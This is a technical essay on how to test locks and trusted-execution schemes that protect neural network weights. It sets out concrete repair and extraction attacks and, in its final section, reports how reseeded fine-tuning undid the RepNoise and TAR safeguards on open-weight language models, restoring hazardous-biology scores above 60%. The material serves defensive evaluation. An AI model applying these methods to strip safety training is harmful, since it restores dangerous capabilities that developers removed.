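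*Gradient Immunity* also excludes attackers who retrain the protected part of the model, reasoning that this takes many more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. The exclusion may make sense for that paper, which aims to stop people from removing a model's safety training. But when a lock makes a model useless, the attack is to retrain the protected part, and a claim with this exclusion would not cover it.

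Public pre-trained models pose a different problem for the argument, because an attacker with little data can do well by using one instead of stealing anything. Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, gave AI agents a public language model, one GPU and ten hours to improve its score on a chosen test. One agent raised Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of calling software functions correctly, compared with 67% for Google's own tuned version. The comparison favors the agent because Google was building a general-purpose assistant, but an attacker who wants one narrow ability may be in the same position as the agent. *TensorShield* (2025) concludes that owners may not need to protect abilities that a public model already has.

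According to Oliynyk and colleagues, 29 of the 47 papers did not report whether the attacker's model started from random or pre-trained weights. *Examining the Threat Landscape* (2025) assumes an informed attacker who fine-tunes open models from the internet. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) finds that the starting points of both the attacker's model and the target model matter. An attacker who trains from scratch is more successful at copying a model that was also trained from scratch than a model that started from pre-trained weights.

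An attacker can also combine a public model with the exposed weights. Zhang and colleagues gave their attacker public models and labelled queries amounting to less than 1% of the training set, then attacked five schemes that keep part of a network inside a TEE, including Magnitude and ShadowNet. The stolen models were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as those stolen when the TEE hid the entire network, although designers of such schemes had generally assumed that the exposed part reveals little more than queries would. With no protection the figure was 4.24, so even with this little data the attacker got roughly nine-tenths of the accuracy available from a fully exposed model.

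Attackers may not be short of data for long, either. In one *PostTrainBench* run, an agent that started with no training data assembled 203,178 programming examples, more than it had time to use. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) assumes that attackers can rarely find a similar dataset online, which looks doubtful for common tasks. Attackers can also use synthetic data. *Attackers Can Do Better* reports a data-free attack that worked with fewer queries than the target model had training examples, although it needs a working model to query. An attacker without one could ask an image generator for a picture of a cat and get the image and its label together.

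None of this helps much with data that exist in only one place, such as images of faults in a particular factory's parts. It is most reasonable to assume a small dataset there, because the data are hard to get whatever the attacker's incentives. For other models, owners should justify the amount of data they assume by explaining how an attacker would obtain it. They should also test larger datasets, up to the size at which an attacker could reach the target without the locked model.

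### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Methods are hard to keep secret because many people use them and the enemy can obtain the equipment, while a key is easy to change. The same reasoning applies to locks on models, whose designs are often published. Sakamoto and colleagues explicitly adopt this principle by assuming an attacker who has the published weights and knows how the lock works but lacks the owner's private information.

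Applying the principle requires deciding exactly what belongs to the key. In NNSplitter, the key includes the positions of the changed weights but not the rule for choosing them, so a test should assume the attacker knows that the original values of those weights were all close to one constant.

Many tests assume a weaker attacker. The attacker in the *LymphNode* test has the model's parameters but doesn't know how the protection works, and fine-tunes for 50 epochs at a single learning rate. The resulting 52.46% is what this attacker achieved with one recipe, and anyone who has read the paper would know more about the protection than this attacker did.

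Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, come closer. Their lock, AdaLoc, sets the 5% of filters with the largest weights to zero, as CoreLocker does, and confines all later authorised updates to those filters. The attacker has every weight, knows the architecture and holds up to 20% of the data. Wang and colleagues say the lock resists "adaptive" fine-tuning, but they exclude from their analysis attackers who exploit the rule for choosing the key.

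That omission matters because, as AdaLoc acknowledges, anyone can find the locked weights by looking for zeros. An informed attacker would give those weights small random values, freeze the other 95% and train only the locked ones. AdaLoc's results suggest that this could work well. When an authorised user adapted a ResNet-152 to CIFAR-100 by training only those same weights, accuracy reached 88.88%, compared with 87.35% after training all the weights in the model. The authorised user had the full dataset and started from the original values, so the attacker would probably do worse, but this is the first adaptive attack an evaluator should try.

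*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* is more careful. It tests its new scheme only with an attack built for older schemes, so it does not claim that the new scheme is secure in general.

### The cost of the cheapest successful attack

Sakamoto and colleagues also give a formal definition of what a lock should make expensive. Let $g$ be the locked model, $\mathcal{T}$ the task and $p$ the target performance. The adaptation cost is

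$$C_{\mathcal{T}}(g \to p) = \min_{\mathcal{A}} C(\mathcal{A}) \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathrm{perf}_{\mathcal{T}}(\mathcal{A}(g)) \ge p$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is any procedure that the attacker can carry out, $C(\mathcal{A})$ is the number of GPU-hours it uses and $\mathcal{A}(g)$ is the model it produces. If the attacker has to try several learning rates or batch sizes to reach $p$, every trial counts towards $C(\mathcal{A})$. An attacker who tries 40 settings for 15 minutes each on one GPU uses 10 GPU-hours. At the $2.50 to $3 an hour that Rank and colleagues give for renting a powerful GPU, the whole search costs $25 to $30.

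The definition covers only computing, but it extends naturally to data. For a computing budget $h$, the data cost is

$$N_h(g \to p) = \min_{\mathcal{A}} n(\mathcal{A}) \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathrm{perf}_{\mathcal{T}}(\mathcal{A}(g)) \ge p \ \text{ and } \ C(\mathcal{A}) \le h$$

where $n(\mathcal{A})$ is the number of labelled examples that the attacker uses for any purpose. An attacker who trains on 400 images and uses another 100 to choose between settings has used 500. If the evaluator chooses the settings with the 10,000-image test set, the result describes an attacker with far more data than the claim allows.

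The two budgets have to appear together because an attacker can trade one for the other. In the linear example, a deliberate search for a sparse correction needed far fewer examples than gradient descent but more computation on each. The two budgets can be roughly compared in money. Labelling 5,000 photographs costs $250 at 5 cents a label, but $100,000 if each label takes $20 of a specialist's time. In the second case, the attacker should spend heavily on computing before buying another example.

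Sakamoto and colleagues measure the strength of a lock by how many times more resources it takes to adapt the locked model than the original. This ratio suits their own lock, DLR-Lock, which leaves the model working, but not a recovery test, where the original already performs at the target level and needs no adaptation. For a recovery test, it is more useful to compare the resources the attack needs with the least needed to reach $p$ without the locked weights.

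Several attackers can share the cost of removing a lock. This is a greater concern for locks that make a model useless, since one repaired copy serves everyone who wants the model. If a repair costs $3,000 and 1,000 people download the result, the cost is $3 per person. The claim should therefore account for what a well-funded attacker could spend on a single repair, even if most pirates have very little money.

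Nobody can calculate either minimum exactly, because that would require considering every possible procedure. A successful attack shows that the minimum is no higher than what the attacker used, but a failed attack rules out only the procedure that the evaluator tried.

### Whether skill is still scarce

Evaluators have much less reason now than in 2025 to assume that most thieves lack the experience to tune a training run, because AI agents have become better at doing it for them. *PostTrainBench* measures how well agents do this work alone, including choosing the data, training method and settings, and fixing whatever goes wrong. Its overall score is 7.5 for base models without further training and 51.1 for the versions that companies tuned themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9, and the best agent in March 2026 scored 23.2. By November 2026, according to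 *TrainExplorer* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 36.23 and a system of several cooperating agents had reached 39.02, under the same limit of ten hours on one GPU.

In the run that gathered 203,178 programming examples, the agent's first training attempt ran out of time. It then used less data, increased the batch size, fixed a missing-file problem and raised the model's score from 0 to 37.3%. Using the agent cost $4.62, plus up to $30 for the GPU. More models are likely to gain this skill, since *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a way to generate practice tasks that models can learn it from.

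These agents were improving intact models, and repairing a deliberately damaged one may be harder. But the routine work is the same, and Rank and colleagues found that agents do best on narrow tasks with a clear score. Repairing a locked classifier is such a task. A thief could also use some methods that the benchmark treats as cheating, such as downloading a model that someone else has already tuned.

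Inventing a new attack probably still takes expertise. *TrainExplorer* found that ordinary agents tend to refine their first idea. Claude Code switched to a different training strategy only 9.5% of the time, compared with 37.5% for the multi-agent system. An agent told to fine-tune a locked model may therefore spend ten hours adjusting the learning rate without noticing that the locked weights are all zero. But once someone publishes that observation, anyone can include it in the instructions. A robustness claim should assume that every attacker tunes competently, and count only the compute the tuning uses.

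## Choosing comparisons and scores

Suppose a lock cuts a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 95.42% to 10%, and an attacker with 10,000 of the training images brings it back to 87.3%. *SubZeroCore* (Moser, Nauen et al., 2025) reports that a ResNet-18 trained from random weights on 10,000 well-chosen CIFAR-10 images also reaches 87.3%. The attacker could therefore have reached about the same accuracy without the stolen model, by training a new one on the same number of images.

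### What to compare the attack with

Two reference points describe the lock itself. The original model's accuracy is roughly the most an attacker can hope for, and the locked model's accuracy before any tuning is where the attack starts. Three more describe what the attacker could achieve without the locked weights:

- The from-scratch baseline is the score of a new, randomly initialised model trained on the attacker's dataset alone.
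- The public-start baseline is the score of a freely available pre-trained model after fine-tuning on the attacker's dataset.
- The hidden-model baseline is the score the attacker reaches when the owner withholds every protected weight and the attacker can only query a working copy. It applies only if the attacker has such a copy, for example in an app on an authorised phone.

The attacker can choose the best of the three and can use any architecture for the first two. The evaluator should give each baseline the same images, labels and tuning effort as the attack. An attack tuned over 40 learning rates will usually beat a baseline trained with only one, even if the locked weights are useless.

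### Three scores

The recovered share is the part of the lost accuracy that the attacker wins back:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{A_{\text{attacked}} - A_{\text{locked}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{locked}}}$$

In the opening example, the recovered share is $(87.3 - 10)/(95.42 - 10)$, or about 90%. This score is easy to read, but it doesn't account for what the attacker could have done anyway. It is also unstable for mild locks. If a lock lowers accuracy only from 90% to 87%, one percentage point of random variation in the attacked model's accuracy changes the recovered share by about 33 points.

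The recovered share is different from "recovery" in research on choosing training data. Liu and Han (2026), in *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, define recovery as the accuracy of a model trained on part of the data divided by the accuracy of one trained on all of it. By that measure, a model that guesses at random on CIFAR-10 has a recovery of about 10%. Its recovered share would be zero if the locked model also guessed at random.

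The gain over baseline shows whether the locked weights helped:

$$\text{gain} = A_{\text{attacked}} - \max\left(A_{\text{scratch}},\ A_{\text{public}},\ A_{\text{hidden}}\right)$$

In the opening example the gain is at most zero, despite the recovered share of 90%.

The third score, the data-equivalent, expresses the attacked model's accuracy as a number of examples. If $f(n)$ is the accuracy of a model trained from scratch on $n$ examples, the data-equivalent is the smallest $n$ for which

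$$f(n) \ge A_{\text{attacked}}$$

Finding it requires a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the size of the training set.

### Learning curves for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST

Much of the evidence on small training sets comes from work on coreset selection, which means picking a small part of a dataset to train on. A survey of the field, *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025), includes results for random subsets of CIFAR-10 in which 10% of the labels are wrong:

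| Share of training set | Images | Accuracy from scratch, 10% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 20.4% |
| 0.5% | 250 | 28.1% |
| 1% | 500 | 34.6% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 57.2% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 67.8% |
| 20% | 10,000 | 79.6% |
| 50% | 25,000 | 88.2% |
| 100% | 50,000 | 90.8% |

Suppose an attacker fine-tunes a locked model on 500 images and reaches 67.8% accuracy, while a model trained from scratch needs 5,000 images to match it. The locked weights have saved the attacker 4,500 labels, which are worth $225 at 5 cents a label, or $90,000 if each label takes $20 of a specialist's time.

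The curve also shows that similar gains in accuracy can require very different amounts of data. Going from 57.2% to 67.8% takes 2,500 more images, while going from 79.6% to 90.8% takes 40,000 more.

Correct labels would raise these scores. Liu and Han reached 95.42% with the full dataset and a ResNet-18, compared with 90.8% here. An evaluator who used the survey's curve as the baseline for an attack with clean labels would therefore set it too low and overstate what the locked weights contributed. It is safer to measure a new curve with the same data and code as the attack.

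The result also depends on which images are chosen. With 5% of CIFAR-10, the worst of 30 random subsets in Liu and Han's tests gave 55.52%, but a rule that favours the hardest images gave only 14.98%. *How much data do you need?* (2024) found that random subsets also vary more when they are small, based on training ResNet-18 on 5,000 to 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. The evaluator should therefore draw several subsets and use each one for both the attack and the baselines.

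Mistakes in the baseline code can have the same effect as poor tuning. Liu and Han corrected nine errors in DeepCore, a widely used code collection. One error had lowered the accuracy of Herding, a selection method, by about 5.9 points with 10% of CIFAR-10. The survey's experiments also use DeepCore, but the Herding error would not affect their random subsets.

*Image Classification with Small Datasets* (2022) describes a workable way to tune a baseline within the attacker's data budget, for datasets of about 50 images per class. The method is to train on roughly 60% of the images, use the other 40% to choose the settings, and then train the final model on all of them. With 500 CIFAR-10 images, about 300 would be used for training and 200 for checking while the settings are chosen.

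Small gains on CIFAR-10 need care because about 3.3% of its test images duplicate training images, according to *Tune It or Don't Use It* (2021). The original model was trained on all of those duplicated images and may have memorised them, and the locked weights may retain some of what it memorised. A model trained from scratch on 500 images has been trained on very few of them. In the extreme case, this difference could make fine-tuning the locked weights look about three points better than training from scratch, and that gain would not carry over to new photographs. A cleaned version of the dataset, ciFAIR-10, avoids the problem.

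There is less evidence for Fashion-MNIST. *Overhead MNIST* (2021) describes adapting MobileNetV2, a small network already trained on other images, with 1,000 to 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images. Accuracy rose by roughly 10 points for each tenfold increase in data. If the same slope holds slightly outside that range, an attacker with 10% of the training set (6,000 images) would score about 3 points lower than one with 20%, and an attacker with only 1% would score another 10 points lower. On the CIFAR-10 curve, the corresponding drops are 12 and 33 points. Locked weights therefore have less room to improve an attacker's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, so high recovered accuracy there is weaker evidence that the lock is broken.

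### Unlabelled images and public models

An attacker with few labels may still have plenty of unlabelled images. In semi-supervised learning, a model learns from the few labelled examples, labels the other images itself and trains on the labels it is most confident about. FixMatch (2020) reached about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 250 labelled images and the rest of the training set unlabelled. Training from scratch on 250 images reaches 28.1% on the survey's curve. *Army of Thieves* (2024) notes that attackers who copy models through queries have used semi-supervised learning after using up their allowed queries.

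Researchers who claim that an attacker holds "1% of the data" should count unlabelled images separately. If the attacker has 49,500 of them, both the baselines and the attack on the locked weights must be allowed to use them.

Public models raise the baseline further. The largest versions of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and their captions, label more than 90% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly without training on that dataset. An attacker with access to such a model doesn't need to steal a CIFAR-10 classifier unless they need a much smaller one, and even then they could train it on images labeled by CLIP.

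CIFAR-10 is still useful for testing protections, since researchers usually treat it as a stand-in for a private task that no public model can do. But an evaluator who uses it this way has to decide which public models an attacker would have, and leave out those that can already do the task. A network trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, is a doubtful choice because it has already learned to recognise cats, dogs and lorries. The same network might be a fair choice if the protected model classified faults in factory parts.

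### When the gain is zero or negative

If an attack only equals the best baseline, the locked weights did not help that attack, however high its accuracy. The attacker could have obtained an equally good model without stealing the weights, so no lock could have prevented this.

An attack that scores below the best baseline is weak, because the attacker could have discarded the locked weights and done at least as well as the baseline. Such a low score is poor evidence that the lock works, although papers often present it as a success.

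The *LymphNode* test is a likely example. In it, an attacker with 10% of CIFAR-10 reached 52.46% accuracy. Training from scratch on that much data gives 67.8% on the survey's curve, even with a tenth of the labels wrong. An attacker who ignored the locked model would probably have done at least 15 points better, so the 52.46% is weak evidence of how hard the lock is to repair.

Locked weights may be a bad starting point for one training recipe and a good one for another. For instance, a small, fixed learning rate may leave the model stuck near its damaged state, while a larger one lets it recover. An evaluator who measures a negative gain should therefore try to improve the attack. If the gain stays at or below zero after a serious effort, it is more plausible that the locked weights are useless, but only for the attacks tried.

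### Five ways of splitting a model

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues made one of the most thorough comparisons of this kind, for models split between a trusted execution environment (TEE) and an ordinary graphics processor, whose memory the device's user can read.

Zhang and colleagues chose one scheme for each of five ways to divide a model. DarkneTZ keeps the last layer in the TEE, and Serdab keeps the first four. Magnitude keeps the ReLU steps and the largest 1% of the weights in the TEE. SOTER keeps a random 20% of the layers there and multiplies the weights of the others by a secret number. ShadowNet keeps only the ReLU steps in the TEE and disguises the filter weights outside it.

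The attacker builds a substitute model, or surrogate, in three steps:

1. Work out the architecture of the protected model and download a public pre-trained model with the same or an equivalent one.
2. Overwrite the public weights with the exposed weights wherever these are available. The hidden parts keep their public values.
3. Query the working model with images, record the labels it returns and train the surrogate on them.

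Before using ShadowNet's weights, the attacker has to remove the random mask that ShadowNet adds to each filter. Several filters can share a mask, and the masks themselves are among the filters ShadowNet sends to the processor, so the attacker subtracts the filters from one another in pairs. When both contain the same mask, it cancels out, and the result is easy to recognise because trained weights vary far less than the masks do. The attacker then puts each recovered filter in the position of the most similar filter in the public model. This matching was correct more than 95% of the time.

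The query limit of 1% of the training data meant fewer than 500 images for CIFAR-10. Neither the paper nor its appendices gives the exact number.

The two reference points were an unprotected model, with every weight exposed, and a fully hidden one. Against the hidden model, the attacker could start from the public model and make the same queries but had none of the owner's weights. The results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 were:

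| Protection | Accuracy of the stolen model | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.91% | 100% |
| Serdab | 93.94% | 97% |
| SOTER | 92.61% | 96% |
| ShadowNet | 91.58% | 94% |
| Magnitude | 89.92% | 92% |
| DarkneTZ | 87.55% | 89% |
| TEESlice | 31.40% | 15% |
| Whole model hidden | 19.88% | 0% |

The last column adapts the recovered share. A split model works normally on its own device and has no locked accuracy to start from, so the hidden-model baseline takes its place. For DarkneTZ,

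$$\frac{87.55 - 19.88}{95.91 - 19.88} = \frac{67.67}{76.03} \approx 89\%$$

Hiding the last layer protected this model more than hiding the first four, probably because early layers detect edges and textures that a public model also detects. The last layer links features to the owner's classes, and the public model has no equivalent.

Closing 89% of the gap still leaves a noticeably worse model. The copy stolen from DarkneTZ is wrong on 12.45% of the test images, about three times the original's 4.09%. But the copy is as good as the original for making adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to fool a classifier. Zhang and colleagues found that all the adversarial images made with the DarkneTZ copy fooled the original, compared with 9.12% of those made with the model stolen through queries alone.

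Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the full results are slightly worse for the defences than the paper's headline range of 3.76 to 3.92 times the hidden-model accuracy. Serdab averaged 4.03 times that accuracy, and ShadowNet averaged 4.28 times, the same as no protection. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, each of the four adjustable schemes had to move all the computation into the TEE before the stolen model performed as poorly as the hidden-model baseline.

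### TEESlice and the principle behind it

Zhang and colleagues traced the weakness to owners dividing the model after training all of it on private data. By then, every weight contained some information from that data. The researchers' own scheme, TEESlice, divides the model before training on private data.

The owner uses a public model as a backbone and keeps its weights fixed. Small extra layers, called slices, connect parts of the backbone, and the owner trains only these on the private data. The owner then removes the least important slices, retraining as needed, as long as accuracy stays within about 1% of the original model's. The slices run in the TEE, and the backbone's large layers run on the graphics processor. Random masks, each used once, hide the numbers that pass between the two.

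The exposed weights are the same ones anyone can download, so they give an attacker no advantage over the public-start baseline as long as the masks and the TEE hold. This argument is stronger than any test result because it applies to every training recipe. It does not cover attackers who copy the model through queries.

In these tests, the trusted execution environment (TEE) performed about 5% of the computation on average. Accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 fell modestly, from 95.47% to 93.65%, and the system processed images about 18 times as fast as one that ran entirely in the TEE.

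*TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the study, covers 20 combinations of model and dataset. Average attack accuracy was 3.85 to 4.56 times the hidden-model accuracy for the five older schemes, 4.57 times for an unprotected model and 1.32 times for TEESlice. The paper also applies the same principle to language models, keeping privately trained LoRA matrices in the TEE and the public weights outside.

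### Was the hidden-model baseline strong enough?

All these ratios divide by the hidden-model accuracy, which looks too low. On CIFAR-10 it ranged from 10.90% to 24.38% across five architectures, where chance is 10%, even though every attacker started from a public pre-trained model. On the survey's learning curve, a model trained from random weights reaches 34.6% with 500 images and 20.4% with only 50, the latter about the same as the 19.88% in the ResNet-18 test. Unless the attacker made far fewer queries than the stated limit, training from scratch would have worked better than starting from the public weights.

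The TEESlice results support the same conclusion. TEESlice exposes no private weights, yet the attack on it reached 31.40%, 11.5 points more than the hidden-model baseline. The difference must therefore come from the surrogate's architecture, the training or chance. When Zhang and colleagues tried two other starting points against the same protected model, they got 25.63% and 17.33%, although both surrogates appear to have been versions of ResNet-18. A baseline that varies this much between similar set-ups is unreliable for comparison.

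A small text experiment used BART, a pre-trained language model, to judge whether film reviews were positive. The hidden-model baseline was 50.92%. A model that called every sentence positive would get the same score on the benchmark's standard validation set, so the surrogate had probably learned nothing.

The attack itself also failed in at least one case. Against Magnitude, which leaves 99% of the weights exposed, it reached 89.92% with ResNet-18 but only 14.31% with the larger ResNet-34. The ResNet-34 score is less than half of what training from scratch achieves with 500 images, so it almost certainly reflects a failed training run rather than a strong defence. The extended study's average still includes this score, which makes Magnitude look better.

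Zhang and colleagues took their query attack and its training settings from *Knockoff Nets* (2019). Later methods get more from each query. *Fully Exploiting Every Real Sample* (2024) reports clearly higher accuracy than earlier attacks with the same number of real images. *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* (2024) improves both the choice of queries and the training. On CIFAR-10, it scores more than 50 points higher than a classical attack that generates its own images, while making 0.5% as many queries. These attacks are difficult to compare because, as Oliynyk and colleagues point out, researchers have no standard way to design or evaluate them.

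The effect of a stronger baseline on the DarkneTZ result is easy to calculate:

| Hidden-model baseline | Gain of the DarkneTZ attack | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| 19.88% (as reported) | 67.7 points | 89% |
| 34.6% (from scratch, 500 images) | 53.0 points | 86% |
| 60% | 27.6 points | 77% |
| 80% | 7.6 points | 47% |

The main finding holds even with a considerably better baseline. Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of queries and training with and without the exposed weights, and the weights made a very large difference in nearly every case. This is good evidence that the five splits leak. The claim that stolen models are about four times as accurate as the baseline is much less reliable, because raising the baseline from 19.88% to 34.6% would cut the DarkneTZ ratio from 4.4 to 2.5.

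Semi-supervised learning can reach about 95% accuracy if the attacker has enough unlabelled images. Against that baseline, the DarkneTZ attack would have a negative gain. The attack would be too weak to measure the leak, and the evaluator would also have to run semi-supervised learning from the exposed weights. The data-equivalent has a similar problem. The attack's 87.55% accuracy corresponds to about 22,500 images on the survey's curve, or about 10,000 clean, well-chosen images based on the result from Moser and colleagues. But the surrogate started from a public model, so the public weights account for some of that data-equivalent. A learning curve for models that start from the public weights would separate their contribution from that of the exposed weights.

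Later work still treats a fully hidden model as the standard to match. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of the field, describes TEESlice as giving the same protection as a fully hidden model. According to *SoK*, TensorShield comes close to that level and runs up to 25 times as fast as earlier TEE-based systems by hiding only the most critical groups of weights. Unlike TEESlice, it depends on experiments to show that the exposed weights are harmless, because the owner trains the whole model before choosing what to hide. An under-trained attack could score close to chance against both such a scheme and a fully hidden model, making the scheme look equally safe.

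## Running the attack strongly enough

Xue and colleagues fine-tuned their locked Fashion-MNIST classifier on 1,000 images for 100 epochs and measured its accuracy every ten epochs. Accuracy was 11.06% after ten epochs, 44.02% after 90 and 51.14% after 100. They stopped there and concluded that AdvParams is robust against fine-tuning. But accuracy had risen by about seven points in the last ten epochs, so further training might have recovered much more.

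An evaluator testing a model they own or have permission to test should try as hard as a capable attacker would. In the earlier example, the attacker has 500 labelled CIFAR-10 images and 100 GPU-hours, and succeeds by exceeding 80% accuracy.

### Splitting the data and checking the code

The evaluator first sets aside the test images and doesn't use them until the attack is over. They then draw the attacker's 500 images, 50 from each class, and save the list so that every attack and baseline uses the same ones. Any images used to choose settings must come from these 500.

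Suppose 200 of them form a validation set. If the model's true accuracy is 80%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{200}} \approx 0.028$$

or 2.8 percentage points, which is too coarse to separate two settings that differ by a point or two. Cross-validation makes better use of the images. The evaluator splits the 500 into five groups, trains five models with a different group held out each time, and averages the five scores. This lowers the standard error to about 1.8 points but takes five times the computing. The final run then trains on all 500 images. No images remain to show when it should stop, so it runs for the number of updates that worked best during the search.

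The evaluator should also check that the attack code works. With the key applied, the model should reach its published accuracy. If it doesn't, the code may be scaling the pixel values differently from the owner's code, which would weaken every attack. The evaluator should then fine-tune the unlocked model with the attack's settings. If its accuracy falls from, say, 95% to 70%, those settings destroy useful features and would probably do the same to the locked model. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* includes this check. Its unlocked CIFAR-100 model scored 90.44% after fine-tuning on the attacker's small dataset, so the settings did little harm. Finally, the attack should be able to repair a very weak lock, such as the one that adds 50 to the "cat" score.

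### Updates and epochs

The batch size is the number of examples in each update. At a batch size of 100, one epoch takes 1 update on a dataset of 100 examples and 100 updates on a dataset of 10,000. An evaluator who trains for 50 epochs on each dataset therefore makes 50 updates on the smaller one and 5,000 on the larger. If the larger dataset gives higher accuracy, the cause could be the extra data or the longer training.

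This can mislead the evaluator. Repairing the inflated "cat" score takes only ten images but about 500 updates. After 50 updates on 100 examples, the gap has narrowed only from 50 to 45, and the model still answers "cat" every time. After 5,000 updates on 10,000 examples, the repair is long complete. The evaluator would conclude that the attacker needs between 100 and 10,000 examples, when ten are enough.

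The same problem probably affected the attack on AdvParams. Xue and colleagues don't give the attack's batch size, but if they used 128, as in the original training, fine-tuning on 1,000 images took only 8 updates per epoch and 800 in total. Training the original Fashion-MNIST model took about 9,400 updates.

It is better to give every dataset size the same generous number of updates and keep the version of the model with the best validation accuracy. Small datasets then go through many more epochs. With 500 images and a batch size of 100, for instance, 10,000 updates are 2,000 epochs. The validation images will show if the model gets worse during such long training.

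### Choosing the settings

The learning rate usually matters most. If it is too low, the weights stay close to their locked values and the damage remains, while a rate that is too high wipes out the features that survived the lock within the first few updates. Either way, accuracy stays low, and the evaluator may wrongly attribute this to the lock. A reasonable search tries seven values from 0.0001 to 0.1, each about three times the last. If the best value is at either end, the evaluator should extend the search in that direction. The evaluator should also try a warm-up, which raises the learning rate from near zero over the first updates, because altered weights can produce very large gradients at the start.

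The evaluator also has to choose which layers to train. Training fewer weights reduces the risk of memorising a small dataset, but an attacker cannot repair damage in a frozen layer. In one comparison, Zhou and colleagues altered only the first layer of a VGG-11, another common image classifier. Accuracy fell drastically, but fine-tuning with 10% of the training data undid the damage. An evaluator who had trained only the last layer might have called the same protection robust. It makes sense to try training the whole network, the last layer alone, and each group of layers in turn.

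Many image networks also contain batch normalisation, which is easy to handle incorrectly. For each filter, a normalisation layer subtracts the mean of the outputs and divides by their standard deviation, then applies a trained scale and shift. It uses the current batch's mean and standard deviation during training, and stored averages of them during testing. A common default moves the stored averages a tenth of the way towards each new batch's values, so after five updates the old values still make up 59% of them ($0.9^5$). A short attack can therefore produce good weights that score badly because the stored averages don't match them. The evaluator can fix this by passing the attacker's images through the finished model to recompute the averages before testing. Another option is to keep the owner's averages fixed throughout, which lets the attacker use information from the full training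 set without having the data.

A model can also be protected by changing its trained normalisation scales and shifts. Zhou and colleagues set all the scales to 1 and all the shifts to 0 in a CIFAR-10 model, which changed 5,504 numbers and cut accuracy to 13.77%. Fine-tuning with 10% of the training data raised accuracy to 59.15%, compared with 48.75% for NNSplitter. They took this as evidence that normalisation values are easier to repair than weights. The true gap may be wider, because an attacker who noticed all the ones and zeros could train only those 5,504 numbers.

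Augmentation adds variety to a small dataset by altering images without changing their labels. Shifting a photograph by up to 4 pixels in each direction gives 81 positions, and mirroring doubles that to 162 versions per image. These versions help much less than 162 new photographs would, but leaving them out weakens the attack. The right changes depend on the data. Mirroring works for photographs of dogs, for example, but it can turn one letter into another.

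Regularisation discourages extreme solutions, and the usual form can work against a repair. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each update. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay setting of 0.0005, a weight that receives no other correction keeps only

$$(1 - 0.1 \times 0.0005)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.61$$

of its value after 10,000 updates. This erodes the good weights along with the bad ones. An attacker who believes that most of the locked weights $v$ are still correct can instead penalise the distance from them, by minimising $L(w) + \lambda \lVert w - v \rVert^2$. If $\lambda$ is too large, though, this preserves the damage too.

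Early stopping ends a run when validation accuracy no longer improves. In the AdvParams attack, accuracy rose only from 10.36% to 11.06% in the first ten epochs, so a rule with a short patience setting could have ended the run there and missed a 40-point rise. The loss is a better guide at this stage, and a run should continue while it is falling, even if accuracy is flat. With the inflated "cat" score, for example, the loss on every other kind of image falls by about 0.1 per update while accuracy stays at 10%.

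All this fits within the attacker's 100 hours for a small classifier. Seven learning rates, three choices of trainable layers and two kinds of regularisation make 42 combinations. If a run of 10,000 updates takes ten minutes, the search takes seven hours, or 35 with cross-validation, which leaves 65 hours.

### Repeating the attack

An attack with the same settings can succeed in one run and fail in the next because the random seed determines the order of the examples and the starting values of any new weights. The attacker can try as many seeds as the budget allows. If an attack works with one seed in five, a single run has an 80% chance of failing, and ten runs have about an 11% chance of all failing ($0.8^{10}$).

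Attackers have less control over which images they hold, so the evaluator should draw several datasets of 500 images and treat each as belonging to a separate attacker, with its own search and its own 100 hours. For each draw, the evaluator should test only the run with the best validation accuracy. The report should give the average, the range and the best test result across the draws. Averaging over seeds as well would understate the attack, because an attacker who trains ten models can sell the one with the best validation accuracy.

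Zhou and colleagues plotted the average and the spread over their five random draws. Accuracy sometimes fell when the attacker had more data, which they attribute to some images being more useful than others. With only one draw per dataset size, they could have mistaken this noise for a property of the lock.

### How small changes undid two published safeguards

The clearest evidence that these details matter comes from research on a different kind of protection. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested two methods meant to keep a language model safe even when anyone can download and fine-tune it. RepNoise aims to stop people from retraining a model to answer harmful questions, and Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) aims to keep a model from regaining hazardous knowledge that its developers have removed. Unlike an accuracy lock,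 both leave the model working for ordinary purposes, but their designers tested them the same way, by fine-tuning the protected model and measuring how much of the blocked ability returned.

The TAR model scored about 25% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, which is chance level, compared with about 71% before the safeguard. According to the original evaluation, two fine-tuning attacks had no effect and a third raised the score to about 45%. Qi and colleagues repeated all three attacks with the original code and settings, using five random seeds for each. The published scores fell within the range of their results, but the attacker's best run of each attack raised the score above 60%.

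RepNoise's designers had turned off shuffling, so every run used the examples in the same order and gave the same result. When Qi and colleagues turned it on and ran the attack five times, the worst runs at two of the three learning rates left the model almost as harmful as the unprotected one. TAR's code turned shuffling on, but a standard library function could turn it off without warning or replace the evaluator's seed with its own. Evaluators should check that different seeds produce different batches.

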